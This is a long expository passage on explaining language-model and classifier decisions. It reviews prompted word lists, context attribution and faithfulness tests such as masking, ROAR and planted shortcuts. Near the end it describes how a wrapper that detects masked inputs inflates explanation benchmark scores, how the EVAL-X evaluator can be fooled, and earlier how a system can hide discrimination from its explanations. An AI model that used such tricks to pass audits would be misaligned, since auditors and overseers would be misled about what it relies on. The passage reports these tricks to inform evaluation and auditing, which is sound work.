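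The most practical result concerns hidden discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system on census records to accept only men, let Merlin show one field per person, and penalised it for showing sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate without sex ever appearing in the explanations. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

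Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring system using a separate Morgana, provided it is as powerful as the company's Merlin. On small tables, the auditor might not need a trained network. With 14 fields, there are only 3,432 ways to select seven, so the auditor could try them all.

The theory covers only tasks with two classes, and Morgana can't remove correlations that are already in the data. Wäldchen and colleagues had deleted marital status and family relationship from the census records because both are closely linked to sex. When they left these fields in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. An auditor would see these fields in the explanations, but would still have to decide whether using them amounts to discrimination.

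## Getting extractive explanations from language models

Select-then-predict training doesn't suit a general-purpose language model that is already in use, but one can instead ask the model which words mattered to its answer, or hide parts of the prompt and measure how the answer changes. Asking takes much less computation, but the words the model lists may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

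### Asking for a list of words

For the review "superb acting, brilliant script", a prompt could read:

> Is the review below positive or negative? After your answer, list up to three words from the review, copied exactly, that mattered most to your answer. Put the most important word first and write nothing else.

The three-word limit is there because models can otherwise list most of a text. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that without precise instructions, models listed 80% of the tokens in short film reviews, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then limited the list for each review to the number of words people had marked, though the models sometimes exceeded this limit.

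Most users have no human-marked words to base the limit on. They can instead ask for a fixed share of the words, or for the words necessary for the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, took the second approach, asking for words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". This wording is useful because it makes the list a claim that a program can test.

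The list can come before or after the answer. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried both orders with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews:

| What ChatGPT wrote | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 92% |
| Answer, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then answer | 85% |
| Answer, then the most important words | 83% |
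| The most important words, then answer | 80% |

A three-point gap is only three sentences, so these results are too close to show which order is better. But ChatGPT did worse whenever the prompt asked for an explanation. Huang and colleagues point out that changing the prompt in effect creates a different model, so a list obtained with one prompt may not explain an answer obtained with another. The simplest solution is to let the model answer first and ask for the words in a follow-up message, which can't affect an answer already given.

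Putting the list before the answer doesn't create a select-then-predict model either. The whole review stays in the prompt, so the answer can depend on words that the list leaves out.

A program should then check that every listed word occurs in the input. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that models sometimes list the wrong number of words or include words that aren't in the input. The program should drop such a word rather than substitute the nearest match, because the model didn't choose the substitute. If a word occurs more than once, the model also has to indicate which occurrence it selected, for example by quoting the words around it.

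### Why a list of real words can still be unfaithful

A list that passes this check is still generated text, like a free-text explanation, and no step measures how much any word affected the answer. The model might list "superb" because its answer depended on that word, or because people who explain positive reviews usually mention similar words.

Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT example reviews with made-up importance scores and found that it copied one. In the example, "great" had a score of 0.825. ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new review, so the score can't have measured the word's effect there. Without examples, ChatGPT tended to give round numbers such as 0.5. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it gave the scores before the answer, and 5.69 when it gave the answer first.

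### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with those of leave-one-out and LIME. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and used that instead. The table shows the results for the version that answered first.

| Source of the scores | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
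|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.23 | 0.20 |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's and came with the answer, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes per sentence.

However, the test barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones, because ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed when words were deleted. It rated "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" at 0.90. Deleting "ever" and "greatest" lowered the rating to 0.80, and it stayed there when only "One of the, movies" remained. Deleting a single word left the rating unchanged for 54.5% of words in the answer-first version and 82.6% in the other. The three methods also chose quite different words. Their similar results are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's scores were faithful.

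Madsen and colleagues tested faithfulness without using the model's stated confidence. The model classifies a text and lists the important words, and a program replaces those words with a redaction marker. The model then classifies the redacted text in a new conversation, with "unknown" as one of the options. The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text. The new conversation is necessary because the model might otherwise repeat its earlier answer or respond to the request for important words.

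Llama2-70B did well on sentence pairs and on simple questions about where a person is, but not on film reviews or longer stories. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was far better than the others on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama2-70B. It did about equally well when asked how a human would classify the text, as one would expect if its explanations listed words that usually signal sentiment rather than the words it had used.

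A model can pass this test without giving a useful explanation. Madsen and colleagues also asked models to reverse the sentiment of a text with as few edits as possible. Given a negative review of a film about Ned Kelly, Llama2-70B rewrote almost all of it. The new version counted as faithful because the model classified it as positive, but the rewrite doesn't show which words of the original mattered. The redaction test, like comprehensiveness, doesn't penalise unnecessary words.

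### Comparisons with human marks and computed scores

Fayyaz and colleagues compared word lists obtained by prompting with scores computed from attention weights, plain gradients and gradient times input. They used a fact-checking dataset, sentence pairs from e-SNLI, and short biographies labelled by medical profession. For each text, they asked the model for as many words as people had marked, then masked the chosen words and recorded how often the prediction changed.

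This test didn't work on the sentence pairs for two of the three open models, Llama-2 and Mistral. They kept their predictions even when every word was masked, so no selection of words could have done well. Llama-2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned models' predictions on sentence pairs that changed when the selected words were masked.

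| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted list | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |

For Mistral and Llama-3, masking random words changed more predictions than masking the words the model listed. This may be partly because the models listed fewer words than requested. Gradient times input also did better than the prompted lists for all three models on the other two tasks, though on the biography task the difference was only about three biographies for Llama-2 and Llama-3.

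The paper concludes that computed scores are more faithful than the models' own word lists, but fine-tuning may have biased the comparison. It trained the models to give labels, not to list words, and may have made them worse at listing. On sentence pairs, the F1 overlap between Llama-3's lists and the words humans marked fell from 43 to 30 after fine-tuning.

The biographies allow a comparison without fine-tuning, because the original models already classified 83% to 90% of them correctly. In this comparison, gradient times input changed more predictions than the prompted list for Mistral (28% against 19%) and Llama-2 (37% against 21%), but fewer for Llama-3 (29% against 37%).

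Brandl and Eberle also tested models without fine-tuning, on film reviews in three languages and news articles about forced labour. They compared the lists of words that models gave when prompted with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score backwards through the network to the input words. On the English reviews, three of the four models gave lists that agreed fairly well with human marks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LRP's selections agreed with the human marks little more than expected by chance. Yet masking the words selected by either method lowered the probability of the answer by similar amounts.

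They found that the most influential tokens according to LRP were often in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a class, rather than in the text to be classified. If a model's answer depends mainly on how the question is worded, an explanation that selects only from the text to be classified can't show this.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On the biographies, the original models' lists also matched human marks better than gradient times input did, with F1 scores of 44, 50 and 60 compared with 40, 38 and 46. Models that are good at a task tend to give plausible lists, but neither study shows that these lists are consistently more or less faithful than computed scores. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

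### Training a model to name an influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried to make lists more faithful by training on leave-one-out scores. Nobody knows the truly faithful explanation of an answer, so they used the highest-scoring word as a likely one and trained the model to name it when asked for the most important word. For the post "I hate waking up early," that word was "hate".

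The models were the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama-2. The table shows how often masking the named word changed the model's answer.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 12% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Sentence pairs | 20% | 46% | 18% | 30% |
| News topics | 25% | 20% | 19% | 28% |

These percentages are low, but close to the maximum possible for the posts. There are only two possible answers, so if masking any single word changes the answer, masking the word chosen by leave-one-out does too. In a sample of 1,000 posts, masking that word changed the answer for 34% with the original 7B model and 30% with the original 13B model. No one-word explanation could have passed the test for the remaining posts, roughly two-thirds of the sample, because those answers depend on several words or on none in particular.

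Training on the correct labels instead of the explanations left the scores for posts almost unchanged, at 13% and 14%. So the improvement didn't come simply from more training on the task.

Doi and colleagues also trained models on two other styles of explanation. In one, the model rewrites the text with the important word blanked out. In the other, it changes one word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early." Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, although Doi and colleagues claim in the abstract that they improved across all tasks and styles.

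Some of the improvement carried over to situations that the training hadn't covered:

- **Other styles:** On posts, the 13B model trained only to name words also became better at blanking out and replacing them.
- **Other tasks:** After training on posts, the 13B model's score for naming words rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news. The other two styles didn't transfer reliably.
- **Longer lists:** When the 13B model could name any number of words, its score on posts rose from 23% to 44%. The improvement held when they compared lists of the same length, which it did not do consistently for the other styles.

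The 13B model doesn't seem to have learned a fixed vocabulary. After training on posts, its explanations often included words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for posts, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news.

A bigger concern is that training changed the answers as well as the explanations. Training on word lists lowered accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% for the 7B model and from 82% to 60% for the 13B model, though the paper reports no significant drop. A model that has become less confident may change its answers more easily when any word is masked, which would raise its score even if it chose no better words. Masking random words in the trained models' inputs would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

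### Objections to masking tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing masking tests are unsuitable for language models. They object that results of the insertion test vary randomly and are sensitive to wording. They also point out that a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer when the text is full of gaps. They recommend measuring these sources of variation instead of treating a single run as conclusive.

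Random variation can't account for all the results above. Huang, Fayyaz, Doi and their colleagues all had the models choose the most probable token at each step, which removes the randomness of sampling. But their results cover only one answer per prompt. Someone using a chatbot that samples its answers might get a different answer and a different list from the same prompt, so a test should generate both several times.

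Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, and a comparison with random words partly solves it. If masking three random words changes the answer in 27% of cases and masking the listed words changes it in 30%, the difference is only weak evidence that the listed words matter more. The comparison has to use the same number of words and the same redaction marker, so that the altered texts differ only in which words are missing.

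If the model answers from memory, its prediction will stay the same when the listed words are masked. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence against the list. Whether it is depends on what the list is meant to include. "Superb" can be a correct partial explanation even if the prediction stays positive when "superb" is masked, because "brilliant" is still in the text. But a list meant to include every necessary word has failed if the prediction stays the same.

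### Attributing an answer to its context

Language models often answer from documents in the prompt, such as search results, and a reader may want to know which passage a statement came from. Asking the model for citations has the same weakness as asking it which words were important, because the model generates the citations too.

ContextCite, a method published in 2024, measures the effect of each passage instead. It works like LIME, with sentences of the context as the units:

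1. Make copies of the context, each with a random set of sentences dropped.
2. For each copy, record the probability that the model gives its original answer.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero.
4. Select the sentences with the largest weights.

In step 2, the model doesn't have to write anything new, because a program supplies the original answer and reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For long answers the product is tiny, so it is easier to work with its logarithm. The program can also do this for one sentence of the answer at a time, so that each statement gets its own sources.

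In an invented example, a visitor asks when a museum closes on Fridays, and the model answers "9 pm" from four sentences:

- **A:** The museum closes at 6 pm.
- **B:** On Fridays it stays open three hours later.
- **C:** It opened in 1911.
- **D:** The café sells soup.

Suppose the program tries these eight sets of sentences:

| Sentences present | Probability of "9 pm" | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
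| A, B, C, D | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| A, B | 0.76 | −0.27 |
| A, C | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| A, D | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| B, C | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| B, D | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| C, D | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| none | 0.04 | −3.22 |

These sets are balanced, so a sentence's weight is the average logarithm for sets that include it minus the average for sets that don't. With random sets, the weights have to be estimated by regression. The average is −1.3 with B and −3.1 without it, so B has a weight of 1.8. A has a weight of 1.1, and C and D have 0.07 each. If the penalty lowers every weight by 0.2, but not below zero, B's weight becomes 1.6, A's becomes 0.9, and those of C and D become zero, so the selection is A and B.

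The selection is right, but the weights don't capture that "9 pm" needs both sentences. Either one alone leaves its probability at 0.10 or less. Because a linear model can only add up separate effects, it predicts a probability of 0.45 for A and B together before the penalty, while the measured value is 0.76. Running the language model on the selected sentences is therefore a better check than adding up their weights.

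### Repeated facts and long contexts

When a context repeats information, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, as with "hilarious" and "funny" in the earlier review. Dropping random sets avoids this. Suppose two sentences both give the closing time, and the logarithm falls by 3 only if both are missing. If the program drops each sentence half the time, each gets a weight of 1.5, because the other is missing half the time.

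But the weight halves with every further copy. If six sentences repeat the fact, each has a weight of only 0.09, and a penalty of 0.2 removes them all. The explanation would leave out the best-supported fact in the context. Treating repeated sentences as one unit avoids this, but the program first has to detect the repeats.

Chance can also cause errors. With few copies, an irrelevant sentence may happen to be present whenever an important one is, and so receive some of its weight. Repeating the procedure with new random sets can reveal this, because a weight that arose by chance is unlikely to recur.

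More copies make the weights more reliable but take more compute. For a context of 10,000 tokens in 400 sentences, 100 copies with half the sentences dropped come to about 500,000 tokens, or 50 times the original context. Leave-one-out would take 400 runs and nearly 4 million tokens. Fitting the sparse linear model can take fewer runs than there are sentences, provided that only a few sentences matter. On a very long context, one could first score whole sections and then score sentences only within the sections that mattered.

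ContextCite needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some commercial models don't provide. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which scores words in the prompt without them. ConceptX removes or replaces random sets of words, has the model write a new response each time, and measures how similar each response is to the original. A second model converts the responses into vectors for this comparison. A word's score is the average similarity with the word present minus the average without it.

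Comparing meanings helps because a paraphrase counts as the same answer. But "The museum closes at 9 pm" and "The museum closes at 6 pm" would probably also count as very similar, although they differ in the only detail the visitor asked about. ConceptX also takes a lot of computation, because the model must generate a full new response for every set of words. To limit this, Amara and colleagues tested faithfulness only on prompts of fewer than 60 tokens, so their results don't show how well ConceptX would work on a long document.

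Editing the words that ConceptX chose shifted the sentiment of responses by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. On prompts designed to get harmful responses, such edits cut the prompts' success rate from 46% to 24%, though some defences that only add safety instructions to the prompt worked better. These results are good evidence that the chosen words influenced the responses.

### Passages that support an answer and passages that caused it

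A passage supports an answer if it gives a reader good reason to accept the answer. It caused the answer, in the sense that ContextCite measures, if removing the passage makes the answer less likely. The table shows how a passage can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

| | Answer less likely without the passage | Answer just as likely without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage supports the answer** | The museum's Friday hours, for "9 pm" | "Canberra is the capital of Australia," for a model that already knew this |
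| **Passage doesn't support the answer** | "You are a woman," for stereotyped advice | "The café sells soup," for "9 pm" |

The stereotype example comes from a set of 240 prompts by Amara and colleagues, who added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to neutral instructions. If the added sentence changes the advice, it belongs in an explanation of the response, but it would make no sense as a citation.

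A person or another model can judge whether a cited passage supports an answer by reading the two together. Testing whether the passage caused the model to give that answer requires rerunning the original model without the passage. A citation can pass a fact-check and still be a poor explanation, because the model may have written the answer from memory and found a matching passage afterwards.

A visitor planning a trip to the museum mainly needs passages that support the answer. A developer investigating why the model gave a wrong closing time needs the cause, which may be an outdated page or a sentence that the model misread. For the developer, the most informative passages are those that have a large weight but don't support the answer. If a supporting passage has almost no weight, the model may keep giving the old hours after the museum changes them and updates the page.

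## Testing whether a selection is faithful

No single test can establish that a selection is faithful. It makes sense to start with tests that need little compute and run on the finished model, then move on to tests that require a damaged copy of the model or a newly trained one.

### Masking the selection and comparing it with random words

The first test uses the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For methods that rank words without a cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

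Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, but both scores are hard to interpret without the scores for random words. On film reviews, for instance, LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. The table gives results for three other datasets, with the random scores averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: random | Attention | LIME | Sufficiency: random | Attention | LIME |
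|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.389 |
| Clinical trials | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.128 |

On the clinical trials, attention's selections were no more sufficient than random words (−0.023 against −0.026), though either score would look excellent in isolation. The classifier was poor at this task, so its output probably depended little on which words it received. On fact-checking, attention was no better than random selection by either measure, and on sentence pairs its selections were less sufficient than random ones.

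In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used a tougher baseline called random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. With about 1,000 model runs allowed per explanation, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This means that a good sufficiency score is easy to get, not that LIME's selections are wrong, since a prediction can have several sufficient subsets.

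A selection that scores clearly better than random selections of the same length has an unusually strong effect on this model's output under the chosen masking method. The test doesn't show that the selected words had the same effect in the intact text.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to masking tests is that the probability may fall because the model is unfamiliar with text full of gaps, rather than because the text has lost important evidence.

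Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

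They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the useless features first. Removing features in this order should not reduce accuracy until only the informative ones are left. But the original model's accuracy fell quickly, so a masking test would have rated the worst possible ranking as a good one.

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. For a finished model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the fall in probability, but they are concerned about how people interpret that fall. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on an unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and its designers' choices.

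In one example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A program scores each word by replacing it with the mask token, which never appeared in the model's training for this task, and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.90, "superb" scores 0.05. A copy trained from another random start might give the mask token 0.20, and "superb" would then score 0.75, even if both copies give every real word the same probability.

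### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but leaves only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words visible. This lowered accuracy on unmasked texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

If a model hasn't been trained on masked inputs, the method of masking matters a lot. Replacing words with the mask token, or stopping the model from attending to them, reduced the accuracy of BERT and the related model RoBERTa the least. Sampling replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although sampling that takes the visible words into account has the strongest theoretical justification. After training on masked inputs, the methods that Hase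 and colleagues retested performed almost equally well, but sampling wasn't among them.

The training also changed the explanations' scores. The table shows results on sentence pairs, in percentage points. Local search starts from random selections and improves them step by step.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on masked inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on masked inputs |
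|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Anchors seems far better than integrated gradients at finding sufficient words for the ordinary model, but the two perform nearly equally for the model trained on masked inputs. Random search is also much less impressive on sufficiency for that model. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find selections that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A search can therefore score highly by exploiting the model's odd reactions to missing words.

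They acknowledge that their training may not remove every effect of the random start. The training also produces a different model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. That person can at least repeat the masking test with a second stand-in value. Comparing the selection with random words also helps, although masking one set of words may still damage the grammar more than masking the other.

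### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model after the removal. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), compares scoring methods over a whole dataset:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
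4. Repeat with other percentages, and with pixels chosen at random.

If a method has found the important pixels, models trained with those pixels removed should do worse than models trained with random pixels removed. On three sets of photographs, three basic methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from many noisy copies of an image, did much better. The original SmoothGrad, which averages those scores, did worse than a single estimate.

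ROAR can't judge one selection for one input, and it tests a retrained model rather than the one that made the original predictions. It can also miss important features when evidence is repeated. If every positive review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing only "superb" won't lower the retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model relied on that word. To address this, Hooker and colleagues remove different fractions of the features and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

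*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can also use the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose a method marks the exact outline of a bird. Removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new model may recognise the bird from its shape. The method then gets a poor score even though its explanation was precise.

ROAR's most serious weakness is that it can give an explanation a better score for losing information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with a small example. Each input consists of two independent coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. One model relies on the first coin, and another wrongly relies on the second. The table compares an explanation that marks the coin each model uses with one that always marks the first coin.

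| Explanation | New accuracy after removal, model using coin 1 | New accuracy after removal, model using coin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the coin the model uses | 50% | 100% |
| Always marks coin 1 | 50% | 50% |

ROAR scores the second explanation higher because it always removes the label. But that explanation is the same for both models, so it can't show which coin each model uses. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked features are informative about the label, not whether the model relied on them.

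Song and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by blurring the saliency maps of image classifiers. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score from a variant, ROAD, in 78 of 81. Some improvements were small, and the results for one method, Grad-CAM, were inconclusive.

The likely reason is that blurred maps select solid patches for removal instead of scattered pixels. Removing a random 50% of the pixels from photographs of birds left the new model with 71.0% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither removal used information about the model. A fair random comparison should therefore match a selection's shape as well as its size, such as by comparing a highlighted phrase with random phrases of the same length.

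### Randomising the weights

Another approach is to set up a case where the tester knows how a good explanation should behave. Adebayo and others (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM barely did. The last two methods produced sharp, convincing outlines of objects, but much of each outline came from the image itself, as it would with an edge detector.

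To apply the test to selections, one can count the units shared by the selections made before and after the weights are randomised, then compare this count with the overlap expected by chance. A large overlap is a strong reason to reject the method for that kind of model, but a small one is only weak evidence in its favour, because it shows only that the selection depends on the weights in some way. Plain gradients, for example, passed this test but did no better than random in ROAR.

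### Planting a shortcut

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives testers a more specific answer to check a saliency method against. Bastings and others (2022) inserted artificial cues that determined the label into training texts, then checked whether saliency methods ranked those cues highest. The cues included single tokens and combinations of tokens, and the models were BERT and a recurrent network.

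Some popular versions of the methods did badly even with simple cues. Results depended on the model and the task, so Bastings and others recommended repeating the test for each new combination instead of relying on a general ranking.

Suppose we add the invented word "zorv" to many positive film reviews and to no negative ones, and train a classifier on them. Before testing any explanation, we have to confirm that the classifier learned this shortcut, which we can do by inserting "zorv" into new negative reviews and checking whether the predictions become positive. If they do, a faithful selection for such a review should include "zorv".

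A method that fails this test shouldn't be trusted to find subtler shortcuts in the same kind of model. Passing shows only that the method can find an obvious shortcut, and it might have selected "zorv" because the word is unusual, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

### The watermark experiment

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility with images in *Feature salience* (February 2026). In an influential 2019 study, Lapuschkin and others had applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Researchers took this as evidence that LRP could reveal what a model had learned, but LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier hadn't relied on it.

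Clark and colleagues created three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They then trained the same type of image classifier on each set, with several random starts and several splits of the data.

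The first group of models did use the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. For models trained on the second set, it was 0.89 in both cases.

Clark and colleagues then applied five saliency methods to every test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever set the model was trained on. The watermark's scores were even higher for models trained only on images without it.

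Whether a test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these ratios, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups of models, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. An edge detector, which uses no model, also gave the watermarked area high scores.

Reversing the numbers that represent brightness changed the results of some methods. Normally 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest, and the watermark brightened the image. When Clark and colleagues swapped the two and trained new models, classification was about as accurate as before. But for two of the methods, a gradient-based version of SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the area's relative importance. The effect also reversed for integrated gradients with the first two training sets. One probable cause is that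 these methods give little weight to values near zero, so swapping the numbers changes which pixels they treat as blank.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visible structure in the image affected the scores more than what the models had learned did. Their evidence is strong, but a high score for an uninformative watermark isn't always a mistake. A model trained on the second set may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal behind it. A watermark may also interfere with the prediction of a model that has never seen one. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important if it is associated with the label, whereas faithfulness concerns its effect on the model. They also tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings.

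A planted shortcut therefore needs a control. We could plant a second invented word, "quimp", that appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. After confirming that only "zorv" changes the predictions, we can test whether the method ranks it above "quimp". If both words get high scores, the method may be responding to strange words in general.

### Raising the scores without improving the explanations

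Masking scores also become unreliable when someone tries to maximise them, an example of Goodhart's law. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised a model's ERASER scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

Their method exploits how easy it is to tell a masked text from an ordinary one. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a full text, a selection alone, or a text with its selection removed. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the class that the selection was supposed to explain. A wrapper around the original model then does one of three things:

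- **Full text:** It returns the original model's prediction.
- **Selection alone:** It gives the explained class a probability of 1.
- **Text without the selection:** It gives the explained class a probability of 0.

For the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", the original model might give "positive" a probability of 0.7, and 0.4 with the selection removed, so the selection's comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, but a user who enters the full review still gets the same prediction and highlighted words.

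The table shows the results on film reviews with BERT. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher values are better for both measures.

| Selection | Comprehensiveness, original | With wrapper | Sufficiency, original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
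| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With this sign convention, the two scores add up to p(selection alone) − p(selection removed), which can't exceed 1. The wrapper raised the average sum from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The sum fell short of 1 mainly because the detector made mistakes.

Random words with the wrapper scored higher than LIME's selections without it. The paper reports the same values for random words on both datasets, which suggests a copying error, but the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures.

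A company that needs to pass an audit might build such a wrapper. Even when nobody is cheating, a masking score is only indirect evidence of how a model behaves on whole texts, because its behaviour on texts with gaps can be completely different. An auditor can make a wrapper less effective by replacing the selected words with natural alternatives, for example changing "great" to "dreadful", instead of leaving gaps that a detector can recognise.

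### Encoded selections that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs so that it can detect encoding. They created selections that used nothing from the model except its predicted label, and counted them as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10 points below the model's.

A simpler method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews. If the model predicts "positive" for a new review, the method selects the words in it that are most typical of positive reviews. It would select the same words for any model that made the same prediction, so the selection can't show how this model made it. The model classified 92.5% of the reviews correctly.

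| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X detected the encoding in selections of one or five words, but not in selections of ten or more. It checks only whether the selected words are evidence for the label, and these words were. If a film classifier relied on the director's name, the selection method could show "masterpiece" for every positive prediction and still pass EVAL-X.

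Anyone who can run EVAL-X can fool it with a single word, by trying the words in the review until one leads EVAL-X to the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also fooled it without access to the evaluator, by training four copies of their own and combining their votes, though the selections needed 50 words to pass. A good EVAL-X score is therefore evidence against crude codes, such as the one-pixel digits, but it doesn't show what the model relied on.

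### Text from a new domain

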